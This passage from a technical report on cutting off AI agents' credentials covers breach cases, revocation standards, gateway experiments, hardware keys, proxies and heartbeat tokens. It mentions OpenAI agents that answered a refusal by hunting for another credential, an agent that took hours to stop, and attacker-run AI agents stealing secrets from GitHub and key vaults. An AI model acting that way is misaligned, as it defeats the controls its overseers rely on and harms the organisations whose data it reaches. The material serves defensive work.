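Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Customers lost their chat agent for 11 days, but Salesloft could take the whole product offline without knowing exactly which integrations the attackers had reached.

### What Drift's customers could do

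Customers could cut Drift's access to their own accounts without waiting for Salesloft to finish its investigation. Workday, which learned of the problem on 23 August, disconnected the app, invalidated Drift's tokens and began checking which of its vendors used Drift. An attacker could have used a vendor's Drift tokens to steal that vendor's copy of Workday's data.

Customers could act only once they knew about the problem, and they found out at different times. PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, learned of a potential issue on 20 August and of the OAuth compromise on 23 August, according to Parekh (2025) in *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data*. Cloudflare first heard on 23 August. The software company Elastic received no notification that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed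 one of its email accounts, which it could have missed if it had waited for a warning.

Cloudflare followed the vendors' containment advice on 23 August, and by 25 August it had gone further, disabling the Drift user account and revoking its client ID and secrets. The stolen data also contained credentials, because customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data and rotated them, and saw no sign of misuse. It could not cancel passwords or keys for other companies' services, so it had to tell customers to do that themselves.

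### OpenCode's stored model keys

In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode exposed keys that only the model providers could cancel. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its hosted service, Console, stores a team's keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so team members can use the models without seeing the keys. Console is in effect an LLM gateway run by another company.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that OpenCode confirmed the breach on 17 October, the day after it happened. OpenCode told users by email that someone had accessed an old system it was shutting down and might have obtained the provider keys saved in their workspaces. The incident affected 1.4% of Console users.

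Even if OpenCode deleted its copies of the keys, the providers would still have accepted the attackers' copies, so it told users to revoke and replace the keys directly with the providers. It also warned the providers, so cancellation did not depend entirely on every user reading an email. According to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits the attackers had used.

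Some users still reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, meaning someone wanted to train a model on the outputs of the providers' models. Experts cited by TechCrunch said nobody had proved this. The attackers' purpose makes little difference to the response, because the key owner pays for the requests either way.

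The security company Safeguard advised users to create replacement keys, revoke the old ones and then update the programs that used them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Programs that still have an old key will fail until someone updates them, but the thief loses access sooner. Safeguard also told users to include keys added by other workspace administrators, which matters because the person who receives the email may not know about all of them.

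### What contracts, notices and shared signals can do

A contract can make a vendor report a problem sooner, though it cannot cancel a token. If it requires notice within 72 hours of a confirmed compromise, a customer could still be unaware for three days. That is roughly what happened to Cloudflare, which heard on 23 August, after Salesloft had revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August. A better contract would require notice as soon as the vendor suspects a compromise, with a list of every credential it holds for the customer, including those it believes are safe. Drift customers could then have decided for themselves on 20 August whether to revoke their email tokens. But no notice requirement helps until the vendor detects the theft, and by then the attackers had been using the tokens for 12 days.

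Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. Cloudflare's customers, whose credentials were in the support cases, depended on Cloudflare to warn them, which it did 13 days after Salesloft's revocation. If a warning passes between companies three times and each transfer takes 72 hours, the last company hears after nine days. Public warnings can shorten this delay. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, urged its member firms and their vendors to disconnect Salesloft's integrations and rotate any credentials that might have leaked. Late warnings were still a problem in 2026, when Trend Micro noted that a leaked-credential alert had preceded the public disclosure of a breach at the hosting company Vercel.

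A notice is more useful if its recipients can check it against their own records. Salesloft published the internet addresses from which Drift normally connects, so a customer could treat any successful Drift login from another address as suspect. Cloudflare also recommends restricting vendors' connections to approved addresses in advance. A stolen token would then fail from the attacker's own server, even if nobody had detected the theft. The restriction would not stop an attacker working from inside the vendor's systems.

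Companies can also use the Shared Signals standards, covered in the next section, to automatically tell each other that a session or credential is no longer trustworthy. Okta, which sells products in this area, argues that the Drift incident exposed the lack of a protocol for coordinating revocation between companies. It concedes that its own Cross App Access works only where one login system controls all the applications, and that revocation between organisations remains an unsolved problem.

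Okta's diagnosis fits only part of what happened. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens for all customers on one day without such a protocol. The email tokens lasted longer because Salesloft believed that only the Salesforce integration was affected, and an automated message sent on 20 August would probably have contained the same mistake. A broader warning that Drift itself might be compromised could have given Google a reason to act eight days earlier. Google would still have had to decide whether an unconfirmed suspicion justified disconnecting a product that many companies relied on.

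The recipient also has to know that a signal is genuine, or an attacker could use false revocations to cause an outage. VERA accepts a revocation only with the delegating company's signature, and it rejected all 500 attempts by unauthorised signers in the LangGraph tests. An attacker who has stolen that company's signing key could still send valid revocations for agents that should keep running. Recipients can limit the damage by suspending access automatically when a signal arrives, but deleting nothing until a person has confirmed the signal.

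Shared signals work only for credentials that the companies involved know about. When a customer pastes a key into a support ticket, the issuer has no record that the ticket contains it. Cloudflare found its 104 tokens by writing software to search the stolen text for strings that looked like its own keys.

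## How can responders tell that revocation has taken effect?

In the invoice example, the responder revokes the agent's certificate and publishes a new revocation list at 14:10, and the CA's software reports success. At 14:11, the accounting system still has the previous list in memory and would accept the copied certificate. The success message shows that the CA has recorded the revocation. Unless a verifier checks the CA's records every time the certificate is used, the message is not good evidence that the verifier will reject the certificate.

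The message confirming revocation can be wrong even when one company both issues and verifies the credential. When a user deletes an older Google API key, the console displays a message that the key "can no longer be used to make API requests", but Leon found servers accepting deleted keys up to 23 minutes later. The console also removes the key from view and offers no way to confirm that every server has stopped accepting it.

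### Sending revocations between systems

An issuer can shorten the delay by notifying verifiers instead of waiting for them to ask. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard way for one system, the transmitter, to notify another, the receiver. The receiver sets up a stream and chooses which kinds of event to receive, and about which users, devices or programs. The transmitter then either pushes each event to the receiver or holds it until the receiver requests it (polling).

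A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines events for "human or robotic users", so they can cover an AI agent. A session-revoked event can specify a user, a device and a customer account together, and it applies to every session that matches all three. A credential-change event reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. For a certificate, it can include the issuer and serial number. CAEP's list of credential types doesn't include API keys or OAuth tokens, so two companies that want to exchange events about those have to agree on names for them first.

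The final specifications were approved on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for three kinds of event, including session-revoked and credential-change, but does not require products to support all three. A company should therefore check which events its verifiers can handle before relying on them.

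An event can also fail to reach a receiver for reasons that are easy to miss. A transmitter may ignore a request to add the invoice agent to a stream but still reply that the request succeeded. While a stream is paused, the transmitter should keep events for later but may drop some, and while a stream is disabled, it keeps none. The receiver can test the stream by requesting a message called a verification event. A successful test confirms delivery, but the receiver may still fail to act on a real revocation.

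A receiver's acknowledgement also doesn't show that revocation has taken effect. Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, tell receivers to check an event, store it and immediately reply with the code 202 before doing any further work, so that a slow receiver doesn't hold up the transmitter. They also say that events "are not commands" and that a receiver may ignore them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether an event is information or an order to cut off access. A 202 reply therefore shows that the notice arrived, but the receiver has probably not acted on it by then.

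### Six stages of revocation

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide this path into six stages. They consider a company whose agents reach tools through several gateways, each of which stores its own copy of the agents' permissions. A receiver takes in revocation events and passes them to the gateways it serves.

| Stage | What has happened | What could still be wrong |
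|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| C1 | The transmitter has saved a signed event for delivery | The event may not arrive |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the event | The gateways may not have received it |
| C4 | Every gateway has saved the instruction to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | An action may still get through |
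| C5 | No action by the agent has taken effect through any of the gateways during a stated period | A gateway may be missing from the list, or an action may come later |

Under their definition, revocation is complete when C0 holds and both C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on the list. The evidence for C5 has to come from the system where the action would take effect, such as a database, because a gateway that wrongly allows a call may also record it incorrectly.

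Liu and colleagues prove that evidence up to C3 cannot settle whether revocation is complete. In one case, every gateway receives the instruction and refuses the agent. In another, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and that gateway lets an action through. The evidence up to C3 is identical in both cases, so a program that checks only that evidence must return the same result. If it reports completion, it is wrong when the connection has failed, and if it doesn't, it can never confirm a revocation that worked.

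A company can avoid the proof's conclusion only by adding an assumption about the gateways. For example, if every gateway refuses all calls after two minutes without a current update from its receiver, responders could wait two minutes after C3 and be confident that revocation has taken effect. This relies on every gateway following that rule, which responders should have tested beforehand.

A draft internet standard called Global Token Revocation distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation, and lets the issuer send an optional notice of completion. Liu and colleagues point out that this notice means only that the issuer has revoked tokens and required a new login. The issuer can send it without receipts from the gateways, so responders should not treat it as evidence of C4.

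### The experiment with eight gateways

Liu and colleagues tested the failure in the proof on 16 AWS machines. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent revocation events to two receivers, A and B, which each served four gateways. The gateways stood in front of a file service and a database. The test repeatedly sent 225 calls, each a request to create a file or a database row.

A firewall rule added to receiver B caused the failure by blocking only its messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the agent's calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them. Each of the 30 blocks in a run had a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase.

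| Phase | Calls allowed per block | Files and rows created | State of receiver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 225 | 0 | Event stored, four gateway receipts |
| Fault | 112 of 225 | 112 | Event stored, no gateway receipts |
| Recovery | 0 of 225 | 0 | Event stored, four gateway receipts |

During the fault, receiver B replied with a 202 and stored the event in every block, so every signal Keycloak received indicated success. Yet in each block, B's four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, or 49.78% of the block's calls. Liu and colleagues built a second set of 16 machines and repeated all 30 blocks with identical results. In each run, 3,360 of the 6,750 fault-phase calls took effect.

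Liu and colleagues caused the fault themselves, and their layout fixed the result in advance, because the gateways behind receiver B handled 112 of the 225 calls. If receiver B had served one gateway instead of four, about an eighth of the calls would have succeeded. Neither the percentage nor its perfect repetition therefore estimates how often revocation fails. The 60 blocks are good evidence that the gap lies between the receiver and its gateways, since access returned when that connection failed and ended when it was restored, but they aren't 60 independent observations of real companies.

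The equipment also limits the result. Keycloak's support for shared signals was experimental, and Liu and colleagues wrote the receivers and gateways themselves. They got the same outcome when they replaced their own code for refusing calls with OPA, a separate policy engine, though that test ran on a single machine. When the engine for the file service missed the update, it allowed all 112 file calls, while the database engine refused all 113 of its calls.

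### The experiment with a live agent

The 225 calls came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an existing test agent, built on the model GPT-4.1 mini, on ten file and database tasks. After the agent's first tool call, they ended its session at Keycloak and waited until both receivers had verified the event. They ran each task twice with normal enforcement and twice with the fault.

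With normal enforcement, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways denied all 31, and nothing changed in the files or the database. In the other three runs the agent stopped after its first call, so those runs did not test the revocation. With the fault, the agent made 344 more calls across 18 runs. The gateways allowed all of them, and 16 runs produced 145 changes in total.

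An agent that receives a refusal often gives up, which leaves fewer calls to count, so the elevenfold difference does not mean that the fault makes an agent eleven times as active. The model is also old and weak by 2026 standards. It completed only four tasks correctly across all 60 runs, including 20 without any revocation. A more capable agent could do more with access that survives, or it might respond to a refusal by searching for another credential, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The 145 changes resulted from a fault that the researchers introduced, and no one has published how often such faults occur in companies' own systems.

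### Receipts that are missing or late

Responders who check for gateway receipts can at least identify which gateways to repair. They may have to send the event again, because once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, Keycloak no longer records it as waiting for delivery and the receiver cannot fetch it by polling. Backman and colleagues allow a transmitter to push the same event more than once, but a receiver must not depend on this. The company's software should therefore resend the event whenever a gateway's receipt is missing, even if the receiver replied with a 202.

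A second route to the gateways also helps, but it can add message traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways with 20% of deliveries suppressed. Combining direct messages with an independent repair route let through about 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 51 when the gateways polled a log. With half of deliveries suppressed, the repair route still let through far fewer calls but exceeded the researchers' preset limit on messages. Because these results are simulated, a company would have to measure the trade-off on its own network.

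To combine the evidence, Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor that starts with a fixed list of gateways, a list of expected calls and an end time. It gives one of four verdicts:

- **Complete within the stated limits:** every gateway has returned a receipt, the period has ended, and the evidence shows that no call got through.
- **Partial enforcement:** at least one gateway's receipt is missing.
- **Indeterminate:** the receipts are there, but the period is still open or some evidence about effects is missing.
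- **Violated:** a gateway allowed a call, or an action took effect.

A violation stays on record even if the missing receipt arrives later. This is the right rule for an incident, because a gateway that starts refusing calls at 14:20 cannot undo a payment it allowed at 14:12.

Liu and colleagues compared the monitor with two simpler rules in eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as proof of completion gave the wrong answer in the other seven. Treating C4 as proof was wrong in five, including three in which an action had got through. The monitor made no errors, but the researchers had designed both the monitor and the cases, so the test is more useful as a warning against relying on receipts alone than as evidence of the monitor's accuracy.

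### Trying the old credentials

Few companies have such a monitor, but the invoice company can collect similar evidence by hand. The responder lists every verifier that might accept each credential, then tries the old credential at each one. The responder should run these tests from a machine that the agent has never used and that holds no other credentials. SSH software, for example, may try several saved keys, so a login could succeed with a key other than the one being tested.

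Responders need to keep a protected copy of each old credential to test whether it still works, and destroy the copy when they finish. They should test with requests that do no harm if they succeed, such as reading an account's status. Recording the time and network address of every test lets them tell the tests from an intruder's requests in the logs.

A refusal is evidence of revocation only if the request would otherwise have worked. The responder cut the container's network at 14:00, so a test from the container would fail even if every credential were still valid. To rule out such causes, the responder should send the same request from the clean machine with a valid credential and confirm that it succeeds. Liu and colleagues made a similar check with OPA, confirming before the revocation that all 225 calls could take effect.

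The times below follow the hypothetical default order, in which the last credential stops working at 14:19.

| Credential | Test | Not before | Why a refusal might mean nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ID | Log in to the secrets manager | 14:06 | The test used the wrong role ID |
| Login tokens | Read a harmless secret with each token | 14:08 | The token had already expired |
| LLM API key | Send the model a one-word prompt | 14:13 | The account had reached its spending limit |
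| mTLS certificate | Open a new connection, then try to resume an old session | 14:14 | A firewall blocked the test machine |
| Token-signing key | Sign a new token and present it to each payment service | 14:19 | The token named the wrong service or had expired |

Trying a new connection doesn't test whether the accounting system closes connections that are already open. To test that, the responder can open a connection with the old certificate shortly before 14:10 and check that the system closes it at 14:14.

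One refusal is also not enough when a verifier runs on many servers. If a share *q* of requests would still succeed and each request reaches a server at random, the chance that *n* tests all fail is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In one of Leon's trials, Google still accepted 5% of requests one minute after the key was deleted. At that rate, ten test requests would all be rejected about 60% of the time, and the responder could easily conclude, wrongly, that the key no longer works. It would take 90 tests to reduce the chance of that result to 1%. The responder should also spread the tests across regions and repeat them until the longest known delay has passed.

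### Checking logs and effects

The responder's tests show how verifiers treat the responder's own requests. To find out whether anyone else got through, responders have to search the verifiers' logs for requests accepted after each credential should have stopped working. Searching the payment logs for "invoice agent" could miss forged tokens, which may carry other names, so responders should search for the old key's ID if the logs record which key signed each token.

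Logs may not identify the credential behind a refused request. Leon used a graph in Google's console that shows traffic by credential to watch a deleted key continue to work. But the graph groups refused requests from all deleted keys under "UNKNOWN", so a responder cannot tell whether a thief is retrying the stolen key or a forgotten program is using another deleted key. Accepted requests are more useful because the graph still lists them under the stolen key.

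Responders should also compare the logs with what the services actually did. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a request whose outcome is unknown after a timeout. Revoking the agent's permission blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the service completed the first. Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment order at 13:59 and receives no reply before the responder freezes the agent. Every later test request could be correctly refused while the payment still goes through, so someone has to look for the order in the payment service's own records.

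### Searching for new credentials and continuing to watch

Responders searching for credentials created since the theft have to check each issuer's records up to the moment the last credential that could issue others stopped working. CAEP can help because its credential-change events include newly created credentials and its session-established events report new logins. A company that stores both kinds of event would have a single list covering several services, but the list would omit any service that does not send events.

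The search should include work that began after the agent stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a program could start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. It recommends disabling such a task before stopping the agent, and keeping records of the work each agent starts, its scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. During an emergency, responders may not know about the task, so they should look for jobs that started shortly after 14:00 and find out which credentials those jobs used.

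The responder should keep watching until at least 15:00 the next day. A scheduled payment could run at 02:00, and if one copy of the accounting system missed the revocation list, the certificate could still give access until 15:00. The secret ID, LLM API key and signing key have no expiry date, so an alert for any attempt to use them should stay in place permanently.

At the end of that period, the responder can report that the named verifiers refused the old credentials in every test, and that their logs and records show no action with those credentials between 14:19 and 15:00 the next day. This claim is narrower than "the agent's access is revoked", but other people can check it and see if a verifier is missing from the list.

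### Systems that responders cannot test

Responders cannot test some systems, for example because another company runs the verifier, the only available request would move real money, or they have no copy of the old credential. They should record such a system as unknown and assume that the credential still works there. The "indeterminate" verdicts in the monitor and in Zhu and Wang's protocol follow the same principle. If a system does not log successful requests, a log with no suspicious entries is weak evidence that revocation has taken effect.

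Responders can ask the operator for better evidence. If the company behind the bank-check agent replies that it has received the revocation, that is only C3. The invoice company should ask for the time each server began refusing the agent and a list of any requests accepted since 14:00. The answers still depend on the other company's honesty and competence, so they are weaker evidence than a direct test but much better than an acknowledgement.

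Until that evidence arrives, the company can limit what the credential can do. It could suspend payments to any supplier whose bank details changed that day, remove permissions from the account behind the credential, or block the connection between the two companies. If the credential has an expiry date, the company can lift these restrictions once it has expired and enough time has passed for the longest possible connection to end, provided nobody can renew the credential. Without an expiry date, waiting longer does not make the system safer.

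A verifier that is switched off also counts as unknown, because a timed-out request doesn't show whether it would reject the revoked credential. Suppose a payment service is down for maintenance when the responder withdraws the signing key. If it restarts with the old public key still on its disk, it could accept forged tokens as soon as it reconnects. Before allowing the service back onto the network, the responder should load the new key set and check that the service rejects a token signed with the old key.

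## Can credentials be designed to fail when the agent stops?

The responder in the invoice example needs about 20 minutes to cut off one agent, mostly because copies of its credentials work without it. Some designs avoid this by tying a credential to the agent's container, keeping its key in hardware or leaving it with a proxy. Others make a credential expire unless a controller keeps renewing it.

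### Tokens tied to a pod

Kubernetes can give a program a token that works only while the program's pod exists. The token represents a service account, which is an identity for programs, and Kubernetes calls it a bound service-account token. It works as follows:

1. When Kubernetes creates a pod, it records the pod under a unique ID.
2. Software on the machine requests a token for the pod from the API server, the central server that controls the cluster. The token contains the pod's ID, an expiry time and the name of the system it is meant for.
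3. The software puts the token in a file inside the container and replaces it before it expires.
4. When someone presents the token to the API server, the server checks the signature and expiry time and then looks up the pod. If the pod no longer exists, the server refuses the token.

A copy of the token on an outside machine therefore stops working soon after someone deletes the pod, normally within a minute or two. If the orchestrator starts a replacement pod, the replacement has a different ID, so the old copy still fails. Kubernetes has supplied these tokens by default since 2021, so many companies already have them.

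Killing the container does not revoke a copied token, however, because Kubernetes usually restarts the container inside the same pod, which keeps its ID. Freezing the container also leaves the token working, because the pod still exists. Responders who freeze an agent to copy its memory have to either work quickly and then delete the pod, or delete the service account, which also cuts off every other pod that uses it.

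The system that receives the token must also check it with the API server. A system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a copy until it expires, even if the pod has been deleted. Someone can also exchange the token for another credential before the pod is deleted. Suppose the invoice company replaces the secret ID with one of these tokens, and its secrets manager checks the token with the API server at each login. After responders delete the pod, nobody can log in with a copy, but login tokens that the secrets manager has already issued keep working for up to 60 minutes.

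### Keys that stay in hardware

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, adapts passkeys to agents. A passkey is a login method in which a person's phone or laptop keeps a separate private key for each website, often in secure hardware. In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator does this for the agent:

1. The authenticator creates a key in secure hardware for one agent and one service. A person then uses their own passkey to sign a "mandate", which sets out what the agent may do there and until when.
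2. When the agent wants to use the service, the software that launched it takes the service's address from the live connection. The model cannot supply a false one.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate and confirms that it launched the process making the request. It then signs a fresh challenge from the service.
4. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the key.

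If the agent stops, the authenticator has no process to sign for. An intruder who copied the access token cannot use it without the key, which never left the hardware. Each key lasts for a single task in the cloud, but on a developer's machine it lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it.

The authenticator can also destroy a key when the company's login provider reports a revocation. An ordinary revocation notice doesn't work if the service never receives it, but destroying the only copy of a key still prevents its further use.

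Ganesan has not built a full version, so the evidence is an argument and a comparison with five past incidents. He judges that the design would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one of the three, malicious versions of the software package Nx stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025. Hardware keys would have left nothing on disk to steal, but only for services that had adopted the scheme. For other services, the authenticator may have to hold an ordinary token and use it on the agent's behalf.

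An intruder who controls a running agent can still do anything the mandate allows, such as entering false invoices through the invoice agent. Ganesan's design can require a person to approve risky actions, but he acknowledges that people may tire of the requests and stop reading them. Most desktop operating systems also cannot prove which process asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on an ordinary software check that someone with administrator rights can defeat. Killing the agent would not stop an intruder with those rights, who could have another process request signatures.

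### Proxies that attach the credential

A proxy can hold the credential instead of the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the service. LLM gateways do this for model keys, and the same method works for other services.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a proxy of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. All five researchers work for Corvic, which makes the product. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in the product's sandbox, the isolated environment where agents' code executes, and looked for ways to find or misuse the stored keys. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

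In the first experiment, the code had access to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In the second, it had access to GitHub. The probes looked for keys in the places where an intruder would probably look:

- **Environment variables.** The sandbox had 20, and none contained a recognisable credential.
- **Files.** None of the 12 usual credential locations existed.
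- **Cloud metadata addresses.** These can supply cloud credentials to programs on a machine. Both requests timed out after six seconds.
- **Other websites.** Echo services, which return whatever request they receive, showed no key. OpenAI's API rejected the requests because they had no credential.

GitHub accepted a request even though the code contained no key, so the proxy must have added one. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

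The FRED request failed because Corvic's proxy put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration error that did not expose the key. The failure weakens the first experiment, because no successful request confirmed that the proxy had a working FRED key to attach. The GitHub experiment is better evidence, since its key worked for GitHub and did not appear elsewhere.

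The study did not test stopping the agent or trying the connection from another program afterwards. It therefore supports the claim that code in the sandbox could not find the key, but not the claim that access ends when the sandbox does. Whether access ends depends on how the proxy identifies its callers. If it accepts requests only from a particular pod, deleting the pod ends the access. If it accepts an ordinary password from the agent, an intruder can copy that password and use the proxy from any machine that can reach it.

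A proxy also does not reduce what the key allows. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger from a connection with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the proxy and 15 with it. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the small difference is plausible because a compromised agent can still ask the proxy to do anything the key permits.

*SUDP* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter arrangement, in which each authorisation covers one specific operation, names who may use it and has a time limit. An agent permitted to enter one invoice could not use that permission to change a supplier's bank details, and once the agent stopped, only its unused authorisations would remain.

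Like an LLM gateway, the proxy is an attractive target. If an intruder takes it over, stopping the agent does not help, and the company has to revoke every key that the proxy held.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

An agent may have started dozens of sub-agents on other machines, where one command will not stop them all. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that stop working when the parent agent does:

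1. The parent gives each sub-agent a private key and a credential that names the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the current time period. This is the heartbeat, and the parent sends it to all its sub-agents.
3. To use a service, a sub-agent signs the service's fresh challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it does not have to contact anyone.

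Let *W* be the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. After the parent stops, a sub-agent can keep authenticating for at most

*W* + *h* + *ε*.

With Deochake's recommended settings and a one-second clock difference, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. The services don't need to receive a revocation notice, so the limit holds even when the network between them and the parent fails.

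With synchronised clocks, the longest access Deochake measured at these settings was 39.2 seconds. He also ran five sub-agents on the model GPT-4o mini and killed the program that directed them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats sent more often than the recommended setting, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. They made about four calls a second in both cases, so the totals differ because of how long they had access. At that rate, the recommended settings would allow about 160 calls.

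The design has several weaknesses:

- **A stolen sub-agent key works while the parent runs.** In one test, someone with a copied key and heartbeat could authenticate alongside the real sub-agent until 13.2 seconds after the parent was gone. The thief would need to keep obtaining fresh heartbeats, and could do so from inside the sub-agent.
- **A stolen heartbeat key removes the limit.** The thief can sign new heartbeats after the parent stops. Deochake therefore assumes that the parent keeps this key in secure hardware. If it leaks anyway, every service has to stop trusting it, as with any stolen signing key.
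- **Excluding one sub-agent may not work.** The parent can stop sending heartbeats to a sub-agent that it no longer trusts. But all the sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could continue if it got a copy from another.
- **Slow clocks extend access.** When a service's clock was 30 seconds behind, access lasted 70 seconds.

Healthy agents also depend on the heartbeats. In a simulation that dropped 10% of them, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of legitimate attempts. But a real outage could stop all the heartbeats at once, and every sub-agent would lose access within 40 seconds. The parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover planned interruptions, but anyone who copies them gets the same extra time.

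Zhu and Wang accept that heartbeats can cut off a whole hierarchy of agents if the assumptions about timing and keys hold. Companies would also have to change their services to check heartbeats, which is easy for internal systems but much harder for outside ones.

### How short should a token's lifetime be?

Short-lived tokens need fewer changes, because most verifiers already check expiry times. But they create more work for the issuer and leave less time to repair it when it fails.

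Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each renews its token halfway through the token's lifetime *L*, or 2/*L* times per unit of time. In the worst case, an intruder copies a token just after the issuer creates it and can use the copy for the whole of *L*, even if responders stop all further issuance immediately. If the issuer fails, agents that were about to renew lose access after *L*/2, and agents that had just renewed lose it after *L*.

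| Token lifetime | Worst-case exposure | Renewals a day for 1,000 agents | How long the fleet survives an issuer outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 576,000 | 2.5 minutes until the first agents fail, 5 until the last |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 48,000 | 30 minutes until the first, 60 until the last |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 2,000 | 12 hours until the first, 24 until the last |

The 576,000 renewals average fewer than seven a second, which a modern server should handle easily. The outage is the bigger problem, because with five-minute tokens, agents start to fail before an on-call engineer is likely to have begun working on it. With 24-hour tokens, the company has half a day to repair the issuer.

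Renewing earlier helps a little. If agents renew five-minute tokens every minute, every agent can keep working through a four-minute outage, but the issuer has to handle 1.44 million renewals a day. No agent can keep working for longer than *L* during an outage, because a verifier that cannot distinguish the agent's token from a thief's copy has to accept both for the same length of time.

*SoK* (2024), a review of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials, describes a similar trade-off. Short-lived credentials are easy to check, but the issuer cannot revoke them immediately, and lifetimes that are too short overburden the issuer.

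A company can give tokens different lifetimes depending on their use. It could use five-minute tokens for payments, where a thief can do serious damage in an hour, and 24-hour tokens for reading public documents. As with certificates, the time a service keeps a connection open adds to the exposure.

### Short lifetimes against fast attacks

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. In one intrusion, an agent found one and signed in to Microsoft's login service as the application. It began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager, five minutes after the search began, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). Some of the agent's requests to the vault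 failed at first because they used the wrong version of the interface, but it corrected this and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Reports also differ on which software was used, though this doesn't affect the timing. Help Net Security links the intrusion to ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-run security testing, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general.

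Microsoft described another fast intrusion on 1 December. Attackers queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after their first detected activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*. Microsoft concluded that an AI framework had assisted parts of the operation, but could not establish that it had run the whole attack. The FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

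None of the token lifetimes considered here reliably prevents the first theft. At the speed of the first intrusion, a five-minute token could last long enough for an intruder to reach the vault. A one-hour token would last 12 times as long as the full five-minute sequence, and a 24-hour token 288 times as long. Heartbeats allow 40 seconds, which would be too short for the full sequence but long enough for the agent to correct its failed requests.

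Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped in Microsoft's case, because the application's secret was an issuing credential. The agent could have used it to get a new token whenever the old one expired. Any secrets it took from the vault would also have had their own lifetimes, independent of the token's.

Short lifetimes are much more effective against old leaks. In a test by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, an ARTEX agent found eight of nine credentials planted in a code repository. One was an AWS key that had been removed in the next change but was still in the repository's history. A one-hour token in the same place would probably have expired before anyone looked. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were still valid. Few of those would have helped a thief if they had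 lasted only an hour.

How long an intruder keeps access also depends on how quickly responders stop the agent. OpenAI's staff needed two and a half hours to stop one in September 2026. If an intruder can keep renewing tokens until the agent is stopped, a delay that long could allow 26.5 hours of total access with 24-hour tokens, 3.5 hours with one-hour tokens and 2 hours 35 minutes with five-minute tokens. Shortening token lifetimes from 24 hours to one hour cuts access by 23 hours, but shortening them further to five minutes cuts only another 55 minutes, so a company already using one-hour tokens would gain more by stopping the agent sooner.

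### When stopping the agent would be enough

Terminating the agent would remove all its access only if five conditions held:

- Nobody could use its credentials from outside the process, because its keys stayed in hardware, a proxy attached them, or copies failed when the process ended.
- Every verifier noticed the end of the process within seconds and closed any open sessions.
- The agent had not obtained a credential or created an account that could outlast it.
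- Any work it had queued needed a fresh check before taking effect.
- Nothing could restart it or use its identity to make further requests.

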